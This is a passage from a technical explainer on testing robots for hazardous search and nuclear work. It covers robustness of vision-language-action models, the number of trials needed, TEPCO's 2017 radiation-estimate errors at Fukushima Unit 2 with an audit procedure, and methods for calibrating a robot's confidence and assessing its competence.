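| Model | No change | Viewpoint | Arm's starting pose | Object layout | Lighting | Image noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
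| OpenVLA-OFT | 97 | 60 | 37 | 77 | 86 | 77 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95 | 17 | 44 | 72 | 68 | 51 |
| π0 | 94 | 16 | 7 | 70 | 80 | 79 |
| UniVLA | 95 | 4 | 50 | 34 | 59 | 25 |

Under normal conditions the four are almost indistinguishable. With noisy images, one still completes 79% of its tasks and another only 25%.

Fei and colleagues investigated why several models coped well with changed lighting. Success fell to nearly zero when they blacked out every camera, but three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks when only the external camera was blacked out. Much of the apparent tolerance therefore came from the wrist camera, whose close-up view changed little with the lighting. Smoke surrounding a robot, however, would degrade both cameras' views.

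Rewording the instructions did little harm to OpenVLA-OFT's performance, but on one group of tasks it did about as well with no instruction at all. When the researchers named a different object, success fell almost to zero, and in the recordings they examined, the robot still tended to go for the original one. A robot can appear robust to a change because it ignores the input that changed. Testers of a search robot should therefore include changes that ought to alter the report, such as moving the mannequin to another room.

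In pairwise tests of OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 trials for each condition, combined changes consistently reduced success more than they would have if their effects were independent. For example, if smoke and darkness each left a robot with 80% of its normal successes, and the effects were independent, the two together would leave 64%. Testing each hazard separately is therefore likely to overestimate how well a robot will perform in a dark, smoky corridor.

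Training on varied scenes can help. After further training on more than 20,000 simulated examples, a version of OpenVLA-OFT completed 93% of the tasks with a changed viewpoint, up from 56%. The training examples included the same kinds of changes as the test, though with different settings, so the gain may not extend to hazards missing from the training examples.

Newer models cope better with changes in appearance, but they still have serious weaknesses. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model π0.5 lost only 0.8 percentage points under changed lighting but 10.2 under image noise. The paper's own model lost 0.5 points under noise but completed just 9.8% of tasks when the camera moved. In *RoboLab* (2026), another simulated test, models succeeded in 90–100% of runs when the light intensity varied by a factor of 500, but they depended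 heavily on the wrist camera staying close to its normal position. A robot that knocks its camera mount against rubble could have the same problem.

Physical tests are rarer and cover milder changes. *WLA³* (2026) reports an average success rate of 81.9% for its model on six real tasks with changed object positions, lighting and backgrounds, compared with 66.2% for π0.5. The tests did not include smoke, radiation or damaged sensors, so these figures don't show how well the model would work in a burning building or a reactor.

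### How many trials a pass requires

Suppose a robot reports "person" in 18 of 20 occupied rooms. Its observed detection rate is 90%, but the 95% exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval for its true rate is about 68% to 99%. A robot with a true rate of 68% would have about a 2.5% chance of detecting people in 18 or more rooms, and one with a true rate of 99% would have about the same chance of detecting them in 18 or fewer. *CORE-RL* (2026) explains that intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time at any sample size, provided that the trials are independent and come from the same range of conditions.

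The interval around a measured success rate narrows slowly as the number of trials grows. A robot in *Noise-Invariant Spatial Encoding for 3D Manipulation Policies under Depth Corruption* (2026) assembled a gear in 25 of 30 runs, which gives an interval of 66% to 93%. A perfect score in a short test is also weak evidence. By the approximate formula in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

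Rare misses take far more trials to rule out. If the true miss rate is 1%, the chance of getting through n trials without a miss is 0.99^n. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, testers need enough clean trials to bring that chance down to 5%:

0.99^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

To show with 95% confidence that the robot's miss rate is below 1%, testers need 299 trials without a miss. For a small miss rate p, the number of clean trials needed is roughly 3/p, because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p. After n clean trials, the miss rate could therefore still be about 3/n. For 20 clean trials, that is 15% (the exact figure is 13.9%). If the robot misses once, testers need 473 trials in total to support the same 1% claim. They have to decide in advance whether to run 299 trials and allow no misses, or run 473 and allow one.

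All 299 trials must be in occupied rooms, because a robot cannot miss anyone in an empty one. The 95% means that a robot with a true miss rate of exactly 1% would pass the test by luck about once in 20 attempts. The result holds only for the robot and conditions tested.

Running all 299 trials in one tunnel would not be enough. Suppose a robot never misses anyone in nine out of ten tunnels but always misses someone in the tenth, where wet walls interfere with its sensors. Testers who use only one of the nine will record no misses, however many trials they run, although the miss rate across all ten is 10%. Runs in one tunnel share the same walls, temperature and layout, and often the same operator and sensor calibration, so testers learn less from each new run than from the last.

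Statisticians can estimate how much information is left. If there are m runs in each tunnel and n runs altogether, the effective number of independent runs is about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between runs in the same tunnel. With 300 runs spread over ten tunnels and a correlation of 0.1, the effective number is 77, so a clean record supports a miss rate below about 4%, not 1%. With all 300 runs in a single tunnel, it is fewer than 10.

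How much repeating a test adds depends on the robot and the task. *LEAF* (2026), a test of AI agents that control robots, reran tasks that an agent had failed. With one model, two fresh attempts at the same task had the same outcome in 54 of 60 pairs, so the second attempt usually added little. By contrast, when Cowling accidentally ran one series of ten twice, the robot succeeded seven times in both, but the outcomes matched at only six of the ten object positions, about as many as chance would produce. Testers should do some repeats to measure this variation, then spend most of their budget on tests in new rooms, new tunnels and fresh smoke.

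Comparing two systems also takes many trials. Telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials of each system, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field. Few experiments come near that number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a team at the Toyota Research Institute that does 50 physical runs per task and condition, in random order and without telling the evaluators which program is running. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

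Sequential testing can reduce the number of runs by letting testers stop once they have enough evidence. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, run two control programs in pairs and keep an evidence score that starts at 1. After each pair they multiply it by

1 + ξ(r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the results of the new and old programs, from 0 for failure to 1 for success, and ξ sets how strongly a single pair counts. If the score reaches 20, they stop and conclude that the new program is better, with at most a 5% risk of reaching that conclusion when it is not. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each pair in which only the new program succeeds multiplies the score by 1.5, and eight such pairs in a row are enough. The same method could compare one robot's results in clear air and in smoke.

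The most efficient pass/fail method needed 376 runs instead of 500 on existing records of five physical tasks. Giving partial credit for completed steps reduced the total to between 260 and 286. These savings also depend on independent trials. *AnyRank* (2026) points out that testers cannot get them by watching an ordinary test and stopping when the results look good, because this produces too many false positives.

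Any sequential method needs at least 299 clean trials to establish a miss rate below 1% at the same level of confidence, but it can reject a bad robot much sooner. If the plan allows no misses, testers can stop at the first one, which takes ten trials on average for a robot that misses 10% of people.

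## Auditing the calculation behind a reading

A robot can pass its tests and still report a wrong number on site if somebody has changed a setting since the tests or if the site differs from the laboratory. Both happened at Fukushima Daiichi in early 2017. TEPCO used specks in camera images to estimate radiation dose rates of 530 and 650 sieverts per hour at two positions inside the Unit 2 containment vessel, the steel shell around the reactor. It used dosimeters, which record the dose they receive, to calculate a rate of about 210 at a third position. In July the company corrected these figures to about 70, 80 and 70 grays per hour. TEPCO's *Internal Exploration of the Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel (PCV)* (2017) explains the errors in enough detail for readers to retrace the calculation.

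The Japanese version, TEPCO's *2号機原子炉格納容器内部調査* (2017), explains that the company switched from sieverts to grays because its figures describe the dose absorbed by an instrument. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in a material, and 1 gray is 1 joule per kilogram. The sievert adjusts that dose for the harm it does to the human body. For gamma rays the adjustment factor is 1, so the numbers stayed the same when the unit changed.

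### From bright pixels to a dose rate

Because the number of specks in a camera's images rises with the dose rate, engineers can use a camera as a rough radiation detector. The calculation has four steps:

1. The camera films with its lights off, so that the bright pixels are noise and not part of the scene.
2. Software counts the pixels whose brightness reaches a threshold. The threshold excludes the fainter noise that a camera produces even without radiation.
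3. Software divides the count by the total number of pixels.
4. A calibration curve converts that share into a dose rate.

TEPCO had drawn the curve from tests in which it exposed the camera to a cobalt-60 source. The curve gives the right dose rate only if the threshold and the type of radiation are the same as in those tests, and in Unit 2 both were different.

For the tests, TEPCO had set the threshold at 70 because it expected intense radiation inside the vessel. Staff then lowered it to 50 to check the equipment in a place with little radiation, and nobody changed it back before the survey. The software therefore also counted pixels with a brightness between 50 and 69, which the curve did not allow for. Suppose a dark image has 100 pixels with a brightness of 70 or more and another 260 between 50 and 69. The software would count 100 pixels with the threshold at 70 and 360 with it at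 50. If the curve were a straight line through zero, the dose rate would come out 3.6 times too high.

The curve was also wrong for the site because it was based on cobalt-60, whereas TEPCO assumes that caesium-137 produces most of the gamma radiation in the vessel. TEPCO's later tests and analysis confirmed that caesium-137 makes more noise in the camera image at the same dose rate, so a cobalt-60 curve makes the field seem stronger than it is. One likely reason for the extra noise is that gamma rays from caesium-137 carry only about half as much energy as those from cobalt-60, so more of them must pass through the camera to deliver the same dose.

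TEPCO's re-evaluation corrected the threshold first and then the source. All figures are in grays per hour, with the error range in brackets.

| Where the camera was | Original estimate | Threshold back at 70 | Caesium-137 curve as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the scaffold, at the start of the rail | 30 (10–60) | 10 (0–10) | Less than 10 |
| Near the middle of the rail | 530 (370–690) | 170 (120–220) | 70 (50–90) |
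| Inside the pedestal, the structure under the reactor vessel | 20 (0–40) | 10 (0–10) | Less than 10 |
| On the cleaning robot | 650 (450–850) | 180 (130–240) | 80 (50–100) |

Restoring the threshold reduced the highest estimate from 650 to 180, a factor of 3.6. Changing the source reduced it again to 80, a factor of 2.25. The factors multiply, so the original estimate was about eight times too high. For the 530 estimate, the factors were 3.1 and 2.4.

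The 3.6 probably includes a smaller effect from the change in how the figures were obtained. Staff read the original figures off a screen by eye, whereas the re-evaluation averaged results from 300 to 500 recorded frames, and TEPCO notes that the two methods gave different values. The final figure of 80 also assumes that caesium-137 is the only important source. If cobalt-60 contributed part of the radiation, the best estimate would be between 80 and 180.

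### What the 30% margin covered

TEPCO had published the camera estimates with a 30% margin of error. For the highest reading, that gives a range of about 450 to 850, far above the corrected value of 80. The range would have had to extend 88% below the estimate to include the corrected value.

The margin covered only the scatter in the results of the calibration tests. Scatter comes from random error, which differs from one reading to the next and shrinks when engineers average many readings. If the errors in 400 frames are independent, their average has a twentieth of the scatter of a single frame. Systematic error pushes every reading in the same direction, so averaging does not reduce it. Using the factors above, the highest estimate was roughly

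estimate = true dose rate × 3.6 × 2.25 × (1 + random error)

Averaging more frames would bring the random error close to zero and narrow the range, but the estimate would still be eight times too high. Finding only one of the two systematic errors would not have been enough either, because correcting the threshold alone gives a range of 130 to 240, which still excludes 80.

The two errors need different remedies. TEPCO could have foreseen the difference between the sources, since it had calibrated the camera for an earlier survey in 2013 with images from inside the vessel, where caesium-137 dominates. It could have used a caesium curve again, or extended the range downwards to allow for the difference. But someone has to check for mistakes like the forgotten threshold, because a range wide enough to cover any possible mistake would be useless.

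The margin was too narrow for weak readings, even as a measure of scatter. TEPCO's February handout, *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Investigation at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2017), applied the same 30% margin to the estimates of 20, 30 and 530. The July re-evaluation used 80% for anything below 50.

Readers took the 30% margin as a limit on how wrong the figure could be. AFP's *Radiation level in Fukushima plant at record high* (2017) noted that, even with that margin, the estimate of 530 sieverts per hour was far above the previous record of 73, measured in 2012. The arithmetic was right, but the corrected range for that position is 50 to 90 sieverts per hour, which includes the old record and so does not establish a new one.

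### One dosimeter in four

On 16 February, a second robot, nicknamed "Scorpion", carried four integrating dosimeters into the vessel. These sensors add up the dose they receive, so engineers normally find the dose rate by dividing the increase in dose by the elapsed time. To shorten the measurement, TEPCO used the difference between the readings of two of the four sensors. One of the two, No. 4, consistently read higher than the other three, so part of the difference came from the sensor itself, but TEPCO counted all of it as radiation.

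TEPCO said the measurement lasted about four minutes, and this short duration made the error larger. At 70 grays per hour, a sensor receives about 4.7 grays in four minutes, and at 210 it receives 14. An excess of about 9 grays on one sensor would explain the whole error. Over 40 minutes, the same excess would have added only 14 grays per hour. When TEPCO later calculated the dose rate from the average of all four sensors, it got about 70 grays per hour.

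The dosimeters had a stated margin of 20%, which gives a range of 168 to 252 and again excludes the corrected value. The day before the survey, TEPCO had sensibly warned that the sensors might touch deposits on the floor and therefore not show the general radiation level, but that was a different problem.

### Evidence that misled and evidence that helped

The cleaning robot's camera images filled with noise and went dark after about two hours, which seemed to support the estimate of 650 sieverts per hour. The robot carried no dosimeter, but it was designed to withstand 1,000 sieverts, and two hours at the estimated rate would have delivered 1,300. *Cleaner robot pulled from Fukushima reactor due to radiation* (Yamaguchi, 2017) reported that the robot's endurance roughly matched the estimate. At the corrected rate, the cameras would have received only about 160 grays, a sixth of the design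 limit. An early failure is good evidence of a high dose only if cameras rarely fail early for other reasons, and nobody had shown that.

The estimate also seemed plausible to people who knew the subject. The American Nuclear Society's *Radiation Levels Not "Soaring" At Fukushima Daiichi* compared it with levels near melted fuel at Chernobyl and called it "realistic". Peter Lyons, a former American nuclear regulator, said very high readings near fuel were to be expected, according to Bloomberg's *Tepco Struggles to Communicate the Radiation Spike That Wasn't* (2017). Both were correctly rebutting reports that radiation at the plant was rising. But 80 would also have been plausible, so neither comment was a reason to prefer 650.

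The dosimeter figure gained authority because it was called a measurement. In March 2017, Japan's economy ministry (METI) warned in *The investigation inside Unit 1 PCV (Primary Containment Vessel) at Fukushima Daiichi* (2017) that the camera estimates might contain a large error because they were not actual measurements. It then gave 210 as the actual measurement. The warning was correct, but the dosimeter figure was three times too high.

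A disagreement with the 2013 survey prompted the review. In that survey, TEPCO estimated 20 to 40 grays per hour from camera noise at three points in the vessel. It had calibrated the method on site by matching images with dose rates from an ionisation chamber, which measures the electric charge radiation releases in a gas. Some difference was to be expected because the positions were not identical, but the new estimates were more than ten times as high.

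A second warning was available on the day of the Scorpion survey. At the spot where the dosimeters measured 210 sieverts per hour, the estimate from the robot's camera noise was only 5 to 13. TEPCO published both figures and noted that leftover light might have affected the camera estimate. Even the corrected dosimeter value of 70 is more than five times the top of the camera estimate, and the July re-evaluation gives no new camera figure for that spot.

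TEPCO's spokesman Takahiro Kimoto told Yamaguchi that the results were puzzling because radiation seemed much stronger along the rail than under the reactor core, the reverse of what one would normally expect. The pattern turned out to be real, since the corrected figures also show it. A systematic error that inflates every reading can leave their ranking intact, so the February estimates were still useful for finding where the radiation was strongest, but not for working out how long a robot would survive there. A robot built to withstand 1,000 sieverts would last about an hour and a half at 650 sieverts per hour and more than 12 hours at 80.

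A January 2018 survey supported the correction. TEPCO used a dosimeter calibrated with caesium-137, with a stated error of 7%. TEPCO's *Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel Internal Investigation* (2018) lists 7 to 8 grays per hour inside the pedestal, which fits the corrected value of less than 10, and at most 42 outside it. The outside readings are lower than the corrected 70 and 80, but they were taken at different points, and TEPCO treats them only as reference values because the dosimeter was still inside its housing. The outside readings make 650 very hard to believe, but they cannot show whether 80 is exactly right.

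### A short audit procedure

The case suggests five checks for any reading that a robot calculates from indirect data.

1. Log the settings with every reading, and compare them with the calibration record before the mission. At Unit 2, this would have shown a threshold of 50 next to a curve made for 70. TEPCO had already had trouble with settings in 2011, when a wrong correction constant in a radiation detector falsified its analysis of gas from Unit 1. Weeks later, it made the same kind of error with a different detector on gas from Unit 2, as TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所２号機格納容器（ＰＣＶ）内ガス濃度評価誤り等に対する原因と対策について* (2012) explains. When auditors find a wrong setting, they should therefore check every instrument that staff set up in the same way.

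2. Test the whole calculation with a known source, using the mission's settings and the type of radiation expected on site. With the threshold at 50, a cobalt-60 test would have read roughly three to four times too high and exposed the threshold error. It could not have exposed the error in the curve, which came from cobalt-60 in the first place. A caesium-137 test would have revealed both. The test itself can also go wrong. TEPCO's *福島第一原子力発電所 放射線計測器の誤校正に伴う放射線データの誤りについて* (2020) describes a worker who calibrated radiation counters with an aluminium plate over the reference source, believing this to be the correct method. Up to about 48,000 published values were roughly three times too high as a result. A second person should therefore repeat the test, preferably with another source.

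3. Compare methods that do not share the same errors. The 650 estimate did not confirm the 530, because both used the same threshold and the same curve. Japan's nuclear regulator took more care when it estimated the contamination in the concrete plug above the Unit 2 reactor, where people could not go to take measurements. NRA's *2号機シールドプラグトップカバー下面の汚染密度について* (2022) compares estimates from dose rates at 150 centimetres above the floor, from a shielded detector close to it and from readings inside drilled holes. Calculation can provide another comparison. Okumura describes a method that predicts dose rates throughout the Unit 1 containment vessel by combining simulations with robot measurements, although a prediction fitted to a faulty reading could not serve as an independent check on it.

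4. List what the error range leaves out. For the highest estimate, the entry could have read "650, range 450 to 850 from calibration scatter only; assumes cobalt-60 and a threshold of 70". This belongs next to the number, because readers easily miss a footnote. TEPCO's *Unit 2 Primary Containment Vessel investigation* (2017) labelled the 650 an "estimated value" and explained the method in a note. Two days earlier, Dalton (2017), in *Robot Measures Highest Radiation Levels Yet In Fukushima PCV*, had already reported it as a measurement.

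5. Keep the raw data and show them beside the result. TEPCO could recalculate the dose rates in July because it had recorded the images. An auditor also needs the pixel count, the threshold and the curve, and for the dosimeters the separate reading of each sensor. With all four dosimeter readings on the screen, somebody might have noticed on the day that No. 4 was out of line.

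## Getting the robot to say how sure it is

Software computes a confidence estimate just as it computes a reading, so engineers have to check the estimate against results too. The estimate can be about perception (whether the robot has detected or located something correctly) or decisions (whether a plan will succeed).

### Noise and ignorance

A search robot can be unsure about a room because its data are noisy, for instance when smoke blurs the thermal image until a body looks like a warm motor. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. The robot can also be unsure because the situation is unfamiliar, which is called epistemic uncertainty. For example, the image may be sharp but show a person under a reflective blanket, which no training image contained. Training on more images with blankets would reduce the epistemic uncertainty, but it would not make a smoky image clearer. The robot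 has to move closer or use another sensor to get a clearer view.

A single neural network usually gives one number that mixes the two, and the number can be high even for an image unlike anything in the training data. Engineers can partly separate them with an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. The networks tend to agree on familiar images and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If p is one network's probability of "person" and p̄ is the ensemble's average, then

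p̄(1 − p̄) = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p

The first term on the right reflects noise, and the second reflects disagreement, a rough measure of ignorance.

| Image | Probability of "person" from five networks | Average | Noise | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred but familiar | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Sharp but unfamiliar | 0.02, 0.05, 0.50, 0.95, 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.17 |

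Agreement between predictions is weak evidence that they are correct if the same fault affects all of them. *REDACT* (2026), a method for walking robots with corrupted visual data, compares predictions from different parts of the robot's view and discards those that deviate too far from the rest. Its developers acknowledge that the method may miss corruption that shifts all the predictions together. Smoke that fills the whole view could cause such a shift.

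For quantities that vary across a site, such as dose rate, engineers can use a Gaussian process, a statistical model which assumes that values are more similar the closer together two points are. From a few measurements, it computes an estimate and a standard deviation for every other point. Suppose dose rates in a hall have a standard deviation of 10 millisieverts per hour, and the robot measures one point precisely. If the dose rate at another point has a correlation of r with the measured one, its remaining standard deviation is 10 × √(1 − r²). That is 4.4 millisieverts per hour one metre away, if r is 0.9 there, and almost the full 10 five metres away, if r is 0.1. The resulting map shows where the robot has not yet measured, but it is reliable only if the assumed smoothness is right. The robot could miss a small hot spot between two measured points, even where the map shows low uncertainty.

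### Checking confidence against results

To check calibration, testers sort the robot's reports into bins by confidence and work out the share of correct reports in each bin. A reliability diagram plots confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Calibrated reports lie on the diagonal, and overconfident ones lie below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

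ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |acc_m − conf_m|

Here n_m is the number of reports in bin m, N is the total, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a robot marks 100 reports as 90% confident in clear air, and 90 are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. In smoke, it again marks 100 reports as 90% confident, but only 60 are right, so the gap is 30 points and the ECE is 0.30. If testers pool the two sets, 150 of 200 reports are right and the gap is 15 points, which is wrong for both conditions. If the robot had marked all 200 reports as 75% confident, the pooled error would be zero, even though its confidence would be 15 points too low in clear air and 15 points too high in smoke. Testers should therefore calculate the error separately for each condition.

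The Brier score helps distinguish useful confidence from confidence that is right only on average. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a correct report and 0 for a wrong one, so a lower score is better. Marking all 200 reports as 75% confident scores 0.188. Marking them 90% in clear air and 60% in smoke scores 0.165, because the operator can tell which reports are more likely to be correct.

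Small tests tend to overstate calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated robot makes ten reports at 80% confidence, the share that are correct will differ from 80% by about 10 points on average, just by chance.

Engineers can correct a known bias with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from the robot's raw confidence to the observed results. Fitted to the smoke data above, the curve would lower a confidence of 90% to 60%. In clear air, the same curve would make the confidence 30 points too low, so the correction has to depend on the smoke.

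### Calibration of robot foundation models

*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) tested four robot foundation models on simulated tasks with a robot arm. These models build each movement from a fixed set of codes, called tokens, and assign a probability to each choice. Zollo and Zemel averaged the probabilities of the chosen tokens and treated the result as the robot's confidence that it would complete the task. The models learn these probabilities for individual movements, so only testing could show whether they also predict success at the whole task.

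Two of the models, OpenVLA and MolmoAct, tended to have lower calibration error on groups of tasks where they failed less often. UniVLA and NORA showed no clear pattern. Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. Zollo and Zemel point out that a model can remain sure of its next movement after an irreversible failure. High confidence near the end of a task is therefore poor evidence that the task has gone well.

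They also tried two remedies. One averaged the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, which cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. The other applied a separate Platt correction to each part of the movement, such as turning the wrist or closing the gripper. This reduced the error by almost 20% in some cases, compared with a single correction. Neither result is strong evidence that the remedies would work in smoke. All 20 rewordings go with the same camera image, so averaging over them cannot reveal that the image is misleading. The tests also took place mostly in conditions similar to the training data, without realistic sensor noise.

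### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction gives a range or set of answers that contains the truth at a chosen rate. It works with any underlying software. To put a 90% margin on a robot's position, engineers proceed as follows:

1. They collect n readings for which they know the true position and which they did not use to train the software. Here n is 99.
2. They give each reading a score for how wrong it was, in this case the distance between the reported and true positions.
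3. They sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. They pick the score at place k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With α = 0.1, k is 90. Suppose the 90th score is 1.8 metres.
5. On the mission, the robot reports each position with a margin of 1.8 metres.

The guarantee comes from ranking the errors by size. If a new reading comes from the same conditions as the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, which puts it within 1.8 metres. This argument requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new readings would not change their joint probabilities. The guarantee holds even for poor software, but the margin will be wide.

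For detections, the score can be 1 minus the probability that the software gave to the correct answer. The robot then reports every answer whose score is within the threshold. If it reports both "person" and "no person", the operator knows that the data are not enough to determine whether someone is there.

The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected, but they usually collect only one. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, repeated the procedure 1,000 times on an image classifier, each time with 1,000 randomly chosen calibration images. Average coverage was 90.1%, but only 54.7% of the calibration sets gave coverage of at least 90%. A stricter threshold raised that share to 90.4% and increased the average prediction set only from 1.8 labels to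 2.0.

The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. A margin that covers 98% of readings in clear air and 82% in fog covers 90% overall if the two are equally common. *KEPT* (2026), which presents a method for navigating enclosed spaces in fog, found this pattern in the safety margins around walls. A single margin was too small in fog and so large in clear air that it closed off passable gaps. KEPT instead calibrates a separate margin for each level of severity, and determines the level from what the sensors can observe. Each level needs its own calibration readings, at least 9 for 90% coverage and at least 99 for 99%.

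### When the mission differs from the calibration data

If 60 of the 99 calibration errors were below 0.9 metres and smoke on the mission doubles every error, the 1.8-metre margin covers only about 60% of readings, although the robot still reports it as a 90% margin. The robot's own behaviour can also invalidate the guarantee. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that updating safety margins can change how robots act, and therefore the errors they will make.

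One proposed repair gives more weight to the calibration readings that most resemble the mission. If smoke made up 10% of the calibration readings but makes up 50% of the mission, each smoky reading gets five times its original weight. As *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026) explains, this works if the mix of conditions has changed but the relationship between inputs and outcomes has not. It cannot help with thick smoke if the calibration data contain none. A variant for gradual change gives more weight to recent errors, but operators often don't learn the correct answers needed to measure those errors until after the mission.

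Another repair is to widen the margin. Long and colleagues show that if the change in conditions adds at most a fixed amount to any error, adding the same amount to the margin preserves the guarantee. If smoke adds no more than half a metre, a margin of 2.3 metres is enough. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves a related bound. If the probability of any event differs by at most 20 percentage points between calibration and use, coverage cannot fall below 70%. Both results require a limit on the change, and that limit has to be guessed when the smoke is thicker than in any test.

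*Beyond Confidence* (2025) combines conformal prediction with abstention, which lets the software decline to answer. The tests used rain, fog, snow and motion blur at increasing severity. On a large set of photographs, coverage rose from 90.0% in the lightest fog to 91.1% in heavy fog, but declined gradually in the other conditions. On lidar data, it stayed above 84.5%. These results are encouraging for the conditions tested, but software can maintain coverage by giving longer lists of possible answers, so testers should also report how long the lists are and how often the software abstains.

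None of these methods restores an unconditional guarantee in an unfamiliar place. REDACT's developers treat their thresholds as approximate once the robot is in use, and an operator should treat a 90% margin calibrated in clear air the same way.

### Whether the robot can do the job

A robot may locate a person correctly but still fail to reach the room. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) is a method for estimating whether a robot can carry out its task. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains the method using the example of a self-driving truck that must deliver doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang. The truck plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the available actions, the chance that each action leads to each new situation, and a reward for each step. A program called a solver uses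 the model to choose an action for each situation.

FaMSeC assesses five factors. The examples in the last column apply them to the invented search robot.

| Factor | Question | What could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| User intent | Did the software turn the user's wishes into the right task? | The operator wants every room searched, but the software rewards speed |
| Model validity | Does the model match what happens in reality? | Doors that are open in the model turn out to be shut |
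| Solver quality | Is the plan good enough, given the limits of the solver? | The solver had time to compare only a few routes |
| Expected outcomes | Does the plan usually lead to acceptable results? | The only route crosses a floor that may collapse |
| Past experience | How did this and similar missions go? | The robot got stuck in two of its last five basements |

Israelsen and colleagues have worked out detailed calculations for solver quality and expected outcomes. Methods for the other three are less developed.

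To calculate the outcome score, the software simulates the plan many times, drawing new chance events for each run. One of the truck examples uses 10,000 runs. The user sets a minimum acceptable result. The software then calculates U, the average amount by which runs exceed the minimum, and L, the average amount by which they fall short. Runs on the other side of the minimum count as zero in each average. In its simplest form, the score is

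(U − L) / (U + L)

which ranges from −1, when every run falls short, to 1, when every run exceeds the minimum.

Suppose the search robot must return before its battery runs out. In 80% of simulated runs it returns with 10 minutes to spare, and in the other 20% it would have needed 10 more minutes. U is 8, L is 2, and the score is 0.6. If the successful runs instead have only 5 minutes to spare and the failures are 20 minutes short, U and L are both 4 and the score is 0, although the robot still succeeds 80% of the time. An operator who read the score as a probability would be wrong in both cases. Israelsen and colleagues also warn that a moderately positive score can hide a small chance of a very large loss. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether the robot returns at all, reporting the share of successful runs is clearer.

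The software can then translate the number into words. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) suggests labels from "highly likely" to "highly unlikely". In a 255-person experiment described in *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022), reports of this kind helped people decide when to send the truck. But the boundaries between labels have to fit the decision. If "highly unlikely" covers everything below 10%, a commander with a 2% threshold for searching a room can't tell from the label whether the chance is 1% or 9%.

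The solver score compares the plan's simulated results with those of a slower, trusted solver. A score of 1 means the two perform equally well. On a road network with 13 junctions, solvers that planned between 6 and 10 steps ahead did about equally well. On one with 45 junctions, solvers that planned 7 or 10 steps ahead did far worse than the trusted solver, which planned 25 steps ahead. A robot that plans well in a small building may therefore plan badly in a large one.

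The operator needs both scores. In one truck example, the solver had not finished its calculation, and the outcome score was −1 even though a finished plan did well on the same road network. Someone who saw only the outcome score might have cancelled the delivery when the solver only needed more time. Israelsen and colleagues suggest reporting the factors side by side or using the lowest as a summary.

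### Updating the score during the mission

A score calculated before the mission becomes outdated when a ceiling falls or a door jams. Recalculating it at every step could take too much computing power. Conlon and colleagues therefore recalculate it only when the robot observes something that its model considered improbable:

1. Before the mission, the software simulates the task, stores the predicted observations for each moment and reports a first score.
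2. During the mission, it compares each observation with the prediction for that moment.
3. It calculates a surprise index, the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed. A low index means a big surprise.
4. If the index falls below a threshold, such as 0.05, the software simulates the rest of the task from the robot's current state and reports a new score.

Suppose the model gives these probabilities for the number of obstacles in view: 45% for none, 30% for one, 15% for two, 7% for three and 3% for four. If the robot sees two, the less likely outcomes add up to 10%, so the score stands. If it sees three, the only less likely outcome is four, at 3%, so the software recalculates the score. Even with a correct model, the robot would see three or more obstacles 10% of the time, so some recalculations would be unnecessary.

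Conlon and colleagues tested the method with a simulated robot that chose among three delivery points in an area with craters and dust. The robot made 100 attempts with each method in each environment. When the obstacles stayed put, event-triggered assessment did no better than a single assessment at the start. When the obstacles moved without the robot's knowledge, it led to significantly more deliveries. In a second experiment, the robot's confidence rose when the researchers removed obstacles and fell when they added them.

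The test favoured the method, because the robot's model was a copy of the simulated world that lacked only the new obstacles. Once the robot saw them, its new simulations were accurate. A real robot's model may also be wrong about how its tracks grip a wet floor, and a new simulation would repeat that error. The trigger also depends on the robot's sensors. If dust hides a new crater, the observation may match the prediction and trigger nothing.

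### When the model is wrong about the world

The main objection to self-assessment is that a robot with a wrong model of the world will also misjudge its own chances of success. If every floor in the model is dry, all 10,000 simulated runs take place on dry floors. Running more simulations cannot correct this, just as averaging more frames could not have corrected TEPCO's dose rates. Israelsen and colleagues accept that the simulated data may be untrustworthy from the start, and offer three replies.

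Their first reply is that the standard of success comes from outside the robot. This prevents the software from lowering its own target, but it does not make the simulation represent wet floors more accurately.

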